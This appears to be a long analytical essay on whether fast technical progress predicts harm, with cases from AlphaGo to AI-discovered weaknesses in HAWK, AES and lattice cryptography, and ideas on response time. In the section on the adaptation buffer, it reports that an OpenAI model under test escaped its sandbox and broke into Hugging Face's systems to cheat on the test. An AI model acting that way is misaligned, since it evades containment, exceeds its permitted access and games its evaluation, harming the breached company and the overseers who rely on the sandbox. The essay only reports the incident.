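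Before DeepMind developed AlphaGo, programs for the board game Go played like strong amateurs and could beat professionals only with a head start of several stones. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs and all five of its formal games against the European champion, a result that people had expected to be at least a decade away. Two months after publication, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

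AlphaGo's methods led to programs that taught themselves chess and Go without human games. Human players also improved. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that their decisions became better and more novel after AlphaGo. The direct harm has mostly been to Go itself. In 2020, for example, the Korea Baduk Association suspended a young professional for a year for using an AI program in an online match. Some observers also credit the Lee Sedol match with pushing the Chinese government to invest heavily in AI. If they are right, AlphaGo may have affected military competition far more than it affected Go, but this would be hard to measure.

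AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In the field's 2020 blind test, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while decades of laboratory work had yielded about 190,000 structures. Biologists use the predictions to study diseases and look for drugs.

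Nearly six years after AlphaFold 2 appeared, nobody seems to have traced an injury to it. The protein-design tools that came after it give some reason for concern. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. This was evidence of a real weakness, not of an attack, and the team worked with suppliers to improve the screening before publishing.

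### Working backwards from harm

The opposite approach is to start with a harm and ask how sudden the progress behind it was. Cases chosen this way can show whether a breakthrough is usually necessary for harm, but not how often fast-moving fields cause harm.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It destroyed no files, but so many copies piled up on each machine that computers slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network, though both numbers were guesses. No measure of computing capability jumped that year, and the program's techniques were old. It exploited a debugging option in mail software, guessed weak passwords and sent another program more text than it had room for, a type of attack that a report for the US Air Force had described in 1972.

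The Morris worm would have had far fewer machines to infect two years earlier. Mark Lottor's *Internet Growth* (1992) counts 5,089 machines on the internet in November 1986 and 56,000 in October 1988, an elevenfold rise. Anyone using the worm to study how the speed of progress relates to danger would have to decide whether the relevant field was attack software, which had barely advanced, or networking, where the number of connected machines was doubling about every seven months.

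Image generation, the field behind synthetic sexual imagery, has advanced quickly. The Fréchet inception distance measures how closely the statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones, and a lower score is better. On a common ImageNet test, the best score fell from 18.65 to 7.4 within about four months of 2018, then to 2.97 in 2021. Each step cut the score by a factor of about 2.5. Yet Reddit users were already making pornographic videos with other people's faces in late 2017, before either improvement and with a cruder technique.

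Harm has recently grown much faster than those scores. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a sample of 20,000 images. Its definition of "sexualised" includes people in swimwear, and the researchers could not tell how many of the images were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent.

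Better models explain part of this growth, especially for video, but easier access explains a lot of it too. Grok's surge followed a new feature that let X users alter posted pictures with a short request, and the surge subsided when the company restricted the feature. The technology for undressing someone in a photograph was already several years old. This case supports treating speed as evidence of risk, because a fast-moving field did produce serious harm. It gives less support to the idea that watching for a jump in the technology would have revealed the danger.

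People often cite the third case as a near miss. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes a small company's test of how someone could misuse its drug-discovery software. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers synthesised none of them. A predicted molecule may be harmless or impossible to make, and producing one would also take skill, materials and equipment.

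The software was the company's ordinary working tool, and the researchers did not attribute the result to any recent breakthrough. The six hours measure how fast the program ran, not how fast the field was progressing. The study would be just as worrying as evidence of a hazard if the software had taken twenty years to develop, but it should not be counted as a harm when estimating how often fast-moving fields cause harm.

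### How far the pace should move an estimate

The historical cases affect the inference only through what they show about how much more common fast progress is among dangerous technologies than among harmless ones. In the invented counts used earlier, 10% of technologies were dangerous, and 60% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the harmless ones came from fast fields. The odds of danger therefore start at 1 to 9. Learning that a technology comes from a fast field multiplies those odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 14%.

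All three inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the last two:

| Fast among dangerous technologies | Fast among harmless technologies | Odds multiplied by | Probability of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

For fast progress alone to raise the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 50%, it would have to be nine times as common among dangerous technologies as among harmless ones. The six sudden advances make that hard to believe for computing, since several apparently harmless ones were easy to find. But they can't show whether the ratio is 1, 1.5 or 3. If it is 1.5, someone who already thinks, for other reasons, that a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous should raise that to 60% on learning that its field is progressing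 fast.

Better inputs would require a random sample of technologies from a full register, such as patents or textbook methods, including forgotten ones. One group of researchers would score each technology's rate of progress by a fixed rule. Another group, without seeing those scores, would record the harm over a fixed period of at least ten years, given how long the damage from AlexNet took to appear. If the true figures were 60% and 40%, and one technology in ten were dangerous, the study would need about 530 technologies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 113 algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson collected would be a good start, since nobody chose them for their harms, but at that base rate only about 11 of them would be dangerous.

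### How much a mostly harmless record is worth

Six cases are too few to show how often sudden breakthroughs in computing cause serious harm. Even if we generously treat them as a random sample and suppose that none did, the true share of dangerous advances could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. If AlexNet counts as the one dangerous case, the interval runs from less than 1% to 64%. So this list is no reason to abandon the belief that a third of sudden advances in computing do serious damage.

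Harms can appear years after a breakthrough, so the record looks better than it is. Anyone drawing up this list in 2016 would probably have marked AlexNet harmless. AlphaFold 2 is newer today than AlexNet was when reports of AlexNet's worst uses appeared. First versions of a technology also tend to be poor, and people need time to turn a laboratory result into something that others can buy and misuse. For the same reason, a sudden jump in capability can have gradual effects. Penicillin dramatically improved the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found that its introduction did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten years of earlier progress.

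Some harms are also too indirect to record. Bixby's list of the first successful uses of an early optimisation program in the 1960s includes choosing which mines Britain's National Coal Board should close. Miners who lost their jobs had some grounds for complaint, but it is unclear how far the program was responsible, because the Board made the decision and might have closed the same pits, or chosen worse, without the program. Economists could in principle estimate the difference, but nobody is likely to do so for every optimisation program.

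Military uses are the hardest to judge as helpful or harmful. Richard Garwin, the physicist who pressed Cooley to write the first program for the fast Fourier transform, told him it was for studying crystals of helium. Cooley learned later that Garwin cared much more about detecting Soviet nuclear tests from a distance, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, which stood in the way of a test ban. IBM Research's *The fast Fourier transform* also traces the work to the need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. That purpose was protective, but Garwin also wanted to hear submarines at long range. Doing so protects ships, but might also threaten the hidden missile submarines that each side relied on to deter a first strike.

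The record of Karmarkar's method is similarly mixed. Cheng and colleagues describe an Air Force model for flying patients from a war zone to hospitals at home. The Air Force's own program could plan at most five days of flights, while KORBX planned fifty. They also describe a model for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that tested whether supplies could reach a military operation in time. All of these cases would be rated dangerous if every military use counted as harm, but almost none would be if only proven casualties counted.

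These points weaken the argument that sudden advances are safe, but they do not show that such advances are dangerous. Benefits can also be delayed and indirect. If every apparently harmless case can be dismissed because harm might still appear, no evidence could count against the claim that sudden advances are dangerous. To test that claim fairly, researchers have to choose the period and the kinds of harm in advance and accept the result.

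Someone who worries about AI can also reply that most of these methods are the wrong comparison. The fast Fourier transform turns one list of numbers into another, and a person has to decide what the numbers are for. Chaff helped only with problems that someone had first translated into logical formulas. By contrast, a general-purpose AI system can write software, explain chemistry and imitate a friend's voice, and with access to tools it can carry out a plan with little supervision. A sudden improvement in such a system may raise many abilities at once, including some its developers never thought to test.

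The list gives this reply a little support. AlexNet was arguably the most general of the six advances, because it learned from examples in a way that also worked on faces, X-rays and speech, and it is linked to the most serious harm. But breadth of use cannot be the whole explanation. Heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers came to workshops on the fast Fourier transform run by a committee of the engineering society IEEE in 1967 and 1968, and few methods in computing have spread more widely since. If general-purpose AI is different, it is probably because of how much it can do without a person directing each step.

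The warning signs would then be generality and independence, neither of which is a rate. A system that could plan and act across many fields would be just as capable of harm if it had taken forty years to build, though people would have had longer to prepare for it. Physicists in 1939 could similarly calculate that splitting uranium releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as any chemical explosive, and they learned far more about the danger from that calculation than from how fast explosives had been improving.

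## Broken ciphers: when a sudden breakthrough is dangerous

Within computing, sudden progress seems most likely to be dangerous in code-breaking, because a new way of breaking a cipher can expose every message the cipher protects on the day someone finds it. AlexNet, by contrast, needed years of further work before anyone could do much harm with it. But several of the largest known breaks hurt nobody, while a weakness that did lead to a serious attack had been public knowledge for more than a decade.

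Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher, such as the widely used AES, both sides share one secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate without sharing a secret first. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without secret information. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Digital signatures, which show who wrote a message or a piece of software, rely on similar problems. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and people trust them because many able mathematicians have failed to solve them. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that public-key cryptography depends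 on only a handful of such problems, and that too few people have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the number of steps in the best known attack, written as a power of two. A cipher with 128 bits of strength takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work. If computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware removes half a bit a year. One new idea can remove dozens of bits at once, and a loss of 50 bits equals a century of hardware progress at that rate.

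### Three older breaks

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, while it was still a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key of the smallest size proposed for real use in about an hour on one processor core. That is roughly 2⁴³ steps, and the designers had expected an attack to take something like 2¹²⁸. The difference, a factor of 2⁸⁵, equals about 170 years of hardware progress. SIKE's designers agreed that it was insecure. Hardly anyone had to change anything. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in a browser experiment in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

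MD5 failed much more slowly. It is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the whole file, so anyone who can make two files with the same fingerprint may be able to move a signature from one to the other. Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in its core, and cryptographers began advising people to replace it. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two inputs with the same fingerprint in 2004, and in 2008 another team forged a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

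Most software makers had stopped using MD5 for signatures by then, but a Microsoft licensing service had not. In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It carried a forged certificate that made its files look like Microsoft's own, so it could pose as a Windows update. The forgers had developed their own variant of the attack, which academic researchers had not seen before. Flame had probably been in use since 2010, so Microsoft had had about 14 years to respond to the same public warnings that Flame's makers built on.

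The third break was published before any machine could run it. In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers fast enough to break RSA. It would also break the elliptic-curve methods that now protect most web traffic. The R Street Institute says the threat has been largely theoretical for most of the time since then, but that recent hardware designs have made it look closer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million. The estimate therefore halved about every 17 months on average, although nobody is known to have built a machine anywhere near that size.

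Shor's algorithm is a clear case in which the speed of progress determines when a danger arrives. The faster quantum engineering advances, the less time people have to replace the cryptography that the algorithm would break.

### What Claude found in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found mostly by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST competition for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and Mythos improved on the best known attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

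The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of how much computation the attack takes. The first row is in attack steps, and the other two are in elementary logic operations. The last column is again based on the assumption that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

| Version of HAWK | Cost before | Cost after | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 52 years |
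| HAWK-512, proposed for use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 84 years |
| HAWK-1024, proposed for use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 212 years |

Only the test version can now be broken in practice, which takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys would restore the lost strength but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after publication.

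Green found it concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. If so, other old results may combine in the same way, and a program could find those combinations by searching thoroughly, without being better at mathematics than the people who missed them.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES. The full 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a gain equal to 15 to 19 years of hardware progress. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts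 whether the theoretical speedup would hold in a real run, which nobody can carry out.

Anthropic also described a preliminary result on LEA, a cipher for small devices. For a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos's attack needed fewer than 2³⁰ messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. This is a far bigger improvement than the one on AES, but it also poses no danger to anyone who uses the full cipher.

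### The lattice papers and the December warning

On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers, again with results from unreleased Claude models. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM, which establishes secret keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures, are NIST's main replacements for the methods that Shor's algorithm would break. Both use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the schemes efficient. One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the underlying problems. As the problems get larger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods.

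An attack whose step count grows more slowly with the size of the problem can still take more steps at every size people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 8,192 the new attack takes fewer steps, 2²⁷⁰⁴ against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but at *n* = 256 it takes far more, 2¹⁰²⁴ against 2¹²⁸. A cryptographer would still want to know about the new attack, because it shows that the problem has a weakness nobody had noticed.

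Anthropic's real algorithm is in a similar position. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers called the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The new attack also has its advantage when each component grows, but the standards gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size. The group expected improvements soon and said the key question was whether they would reduce the computation needed to break systems in use. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

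Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint warning about different findings. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and did not name the systems. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they also expected such capabilities to spread, including to cybercriminals and hostile states.

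At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) partly answered the question in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the mathematics itself, had always existed, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers or NIST's post-quantum standards.

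Almost everything else about these weaknesses depends on the companies' word. They have not disclosed which methods are affected, how much easier an attack has become, how or exactly when they found the flaws, or whether both companies found the same ones. The government's assessment provides some corroboration, but the agencies made it with the companies, and no outside cryptographer has publicly checked the findings as the review group checked the lattice papers.

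The phrase "not an immediate threat" could also mean either that an attack still costs too much for anyone to carry out, or that it is cheap but secret. The public is safe in the first case until someone improves the attack, and in the second until someone steals or rediscovers it.

NSA's accompanying guidance offers only weak clues. Matishak and Martin report that NSA tells operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. But NSA doesn't claim in the guidance that anyone has weakened these methods, and it already wanted to replace older public-key methods because of quantum computers. NSA (2022) had published its requirements for quantum-resistant algorithms four years earlier. The agency also allows larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys,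 as a stopgap, which would be strange if it thought RSA at that size was about to be broken.

### What separates the dangerous breaks

The cases differ on six questions, and none of them is how fast the field was moving:

- Can anyone carry out the attack on the full-sized system?
- Is the broken system in use?
- Is a replacement ready?
- Who learned of the weakness first?
- How long does it take to switch?
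- Can someone record data now and read it later?

| Break | Possible at full size | In use | Replacement | Who learned first | Time to switch | Recordings at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE | Yes | Only in trials | Other candidates | Academics, who published | Short | Few, since the browser trial used a second method |
| MD5 | Yes | Yes | Ready years before Flame | Academics, but Flame's makers had their own variant | More than a decade | No, the danger was forgery |
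| Shor's algorithm | Not yet | Yes | Standardised in 2024 | Shor, who published | Into the 2030s | Yes |
| HAWK | No, only the test version | No | Other candidates | Anthropic, which told the designers | None needed | No, it makes signatures |
| Seven-round AES | No | Only the full cipher | None needed | Anthropic, which published | None needed | No |
| Lattice papers | No | Yes, increasingly | Unstructured lattices and other designs | Anthropic, which told outside reviewers | Years | Only if the attack improves enormously |
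| December weaknesses | Undisclosed | Yes | Post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI, as far as anyone has said | Months to years | Undisclosed |

A break does direct harm only if it meets two conditions: someone can carry it out at full size, and people use the system it attacks. The SIKE break did not meet the second, because almost no systems used SIKE. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES meet neither, and the lattice attack does not meet the first because it would take far too much computation. The MD5 break met both. By the agencies' own description, the December weaknesses meet one condition, but the public does not know whether they meet the other.

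If a break passes, the other four questions affect how much damage it does. Flame shows that a ready replacement is not enough. SHA-256, a stronger hash function, had been a US standard since 2002, but the attackers needed only one forgotten service that had not switched. The switch is therefore not finished until someone finds and replaces the last system that matters, even if most users switch in a year.

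It matters who discovers a weakness first, because defenders have no reason to hurry if an attacker keeps it secret. Such secrets can last for years. IBM's designers knew in 1974 about a powerful attack on ciphers that academics did not publish until around 1990. IBM used it to strengthen a cipher, but a spy agency with a similar lead could have used it to read other people's messages. A record of known breaks therefore understates the harm, since victims of a secret break may never find out.

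Someone who breaks an encryption scheme in 2035 can read whatever data they recorded under it in 2026, and no upgrade made after the recording can prevent this. Breaking a signature scheme would let them forge signatures from then on but would not reveal old secrets. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), US agencies warned that attackers could collect encrypted data to decrypt later. NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing so.

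The rate of progress still affects some of the six answers. Faster quantum engineering makes Shor's algorithm usable sooner, and faster progress in AI probably shortens the time before a second group finds what the first one found. But someone who knew only how much code-breaking had just advanced would have greatly overestimated the danger from the break of SIKE and underestimated the danger from the 1996 attack on MD5.

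### How long the switch takes

Governments began planning to replace the vulnerable public-key methods well before AI was involved. NIST opened its competition in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. The most important systems have to switch their methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. It makes sense to switch key agreement first, because only that change protects data that someone is recording now. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030 and to submit plans within 120 days. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic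 Attacks* (2026) gives the same 2030 date for federal contractors, under rules the order asks regulators to propose. Britain's guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, is for large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035.

OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out". They can probably move faster than most, since they run modern software and employ people who understand the urgency. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains that web servers are among the quickest to fix, often by changing settings. Firmware and the chips that check it when a device starts up are among the slowest, and some devices will need new hardware. The NSA wants organisations to begin by listing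 where they use cryptography, which suggests that many don't know.

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a rule for judging whether a switch will be quick enough. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years until the switch is complete, and *z* the years until someone can break the old system. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be readable while it still needs to be secret. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the switch takes five years, and someone can break the old system in 15. An attacker who has been recording the hospital's traffic could then read ten years of records while they are still sensitive, those from the last five years and the next five. Switching in one year instead of five would cut that to six years of records. A state secret that only has to be kept for a month would be safe in either case.

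The lattice papers make it harder to choose a replacement for the older methods. The agencies want people to leave those methods quickly, but the main replacement standards rely on the structured lattices in which Anthropic lost some confidence. The Cryptography Incident Review Group still recommended continuing the switch, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It also recommended hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace one method with another.

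In a well-designed hybrid for agreeing on keys, an attacker has to break both parts. If one part has a 20% chance of failing within the period that matters and the other independently has a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is 2%. The failures may not be quite independent, because an AI system that is good at one kind of mathematics may be good at the other too. But even if one failure doubled the chance of the other, the chance that both fail would be 4%, so the hybrid would still be much safer than either part alone. The same protection worked in the browser trial of SIKE.

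### Does testing AI on ciphers create the danger?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that testing unreleased models for this ability gives defenders time to act. The flaws existed before anyone looked for them, and other laboratories are looking too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people trying to break cryptography with the best AI models "should be encouraged", because surviving such attempts is the only reason to trust it. HAWK is good evidence for this view. If NIST had adopted it and someone had found the attack after it was in millions of devices, its users would have faced a long and expensive switch.

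The argument against testing is that nobody can exploit a flaw until someone discovers it, and testing leaves a record of the flaw on a company's computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so thieves might obtain any attack their models discover. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but outsiders can't judge whether these measures are enough.

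The disagreement depends on three quantities: the yearly hazard *h* that someone hostile finds the flaw independently, the number of years *s* by which a warning shortens the switch, and the probability *p* that the attack leaks from the company that found it. If a leak is as bad as an independent discovery, testing makes a successful attack less likely as long as *p* is below 1 − e^(−*hs*). With a hazard of 5% a year and a switch that ends five years sooner, testing is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 22%. That limit falls to about 5% if the warning saves only one year, or if it saves five but the hazard is only 1% a year, and if it saves no time, testing only adds risk.

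The evidence on the hazard supports the companies' view, though not overwhelmingly. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that such discoveries are no longer rare. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks by researchers at Anthropic and several universities, includes results from three families of models. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones. However, some of those successes relied on recall. The Claude models immediately identified one old cipher and recalled the published attack on it, so the scores overstate how well models find new flaws.

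Announcing a flaw can also raise the hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods, but every rival laboratory now knows that a search is likely to succeed, and the HAWK attack cost only about $100,000. Suppose the warning shortens the switch from nine years to four. If the announcement also doubles the hazard from 5% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable chance of a leak falls from 22% to about 5%. Governments could perhaps have ordered the faster switch without giving a reason, but private companies might not have listened.

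False alarms also do harm. Anthropic gave drafts of the lattice papers to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and rumours spread before publication. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. People who have seen one frightening announcement turn out to be a false alarm may be slower to act on the next, and the agencies' warning came only two days later.

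Checking findings before announcing them would help, but it takes time. Mythos took about a week to discover its attack on reduced AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. By contrast, anyone can check the attack on HAWK's test version by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. The most dangerous attacks run on real systems, so they are usually also the easiest to confirm. The shortage of human checkers will therefore delay theoretical results much more than it delays thieves, who only need a working program.

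If a model can break ciphers, a customer, a thief or a careless employee could use that ability even if the developer never tests for it. People who think the danger is too great have a better argument against training or releasing such models than against testing them, and that argument is part of the wider case for slowing AI. Once a model exists, testing it in secret is probably safer than not testing it, provided that the developer can protect what it finds and the people who run the vulnerable systems act on the warning.

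## Progress against the time needed to respond

Mosca's rule for ciphers compares how long it takes to switch to a new cipher with how long attackers need to break the old one. The strongest argument that fast progress causes harm applies the same comparison to technology in general. On this view, the danger depends on how far a capability advances during the response time, the period that defenders, users or governments need to protect themselves against it, and not on the rate of progress alone. A capability that doubles every year causes little trouble if people can adapt in a month but serious trouble if they need a decade.

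### Control that comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could predict air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, so much depended on cars that it was difficult to change them.

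The dilemma can arise without fast progress, as it did with cars, which spread over decades. Speed makes it worse only if people learn about harms more slowly than they come to depend on the technology. That is likely for harms that take years to show, such as lead poisoning, but less likely for faults that appear at once, because a million users will find them sooner than a thousand would. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, applies the point to AI. If little time passes between the first serious warning and the arrival of highly capable systems, researchers and governments have little time to act on the warning.

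Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, so he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover and undo quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also had other remedies, such as keeping several options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict any harms cannot decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution. He adds that ignorance is rarely so complete, since people in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of a car. AI-assisted hacking is closer to the electric car, because security experts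 already know roughly what the attacks would look like, though they may not have enough time to respond.

Lawyers call their version of the argument the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. In one of them, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant claims that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful rules. One of his examples is American air-pollution law. Congress tied certain requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in the standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

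The ozone case is weak evidence about speed, because a law drafted that way would have failed even if the science had advanced slowly. It better supports Marchant's remedies, which include expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews and faster rule-making. Most of these shorten the response time without slowing the technology. Law is also only one kind of response, and often not the first. For example, a software company can fix a flaw without waiting for a legislature.

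### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people have limited time to prepare for a dangerous AI ability. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive over time, but matching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in a few expensive models and later in models that almost anyone can run. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

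Toner developed the idea as an alternative to permanently keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. In her analogy, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She would instead use the buffer to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such work societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

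Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability sooner, so that preparation starts before anyone has it. Toner warns that neither may be enough if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. A buffer can also disappear suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes already available models much better at hacking.

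The buffer also doesn't protect anyone from the most advanced models themselves. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, it did so to cheat on the test. Hugging Face had no buffer against that model because the attack came from inside the company that built the model. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that societies could adapt in time to AI systems beyond human control.

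### How much progress fits into the response time

Suppose a capability measure doubles every *D* months and protection takes *R* months to put in place. By the time the protection is in place, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*). If the response takes 12 months, the measure grows eightfold with a doubling time of four months and about 3.3-fold with a doubling time of seven months.

| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 14 months |
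|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64-fold | 10.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |

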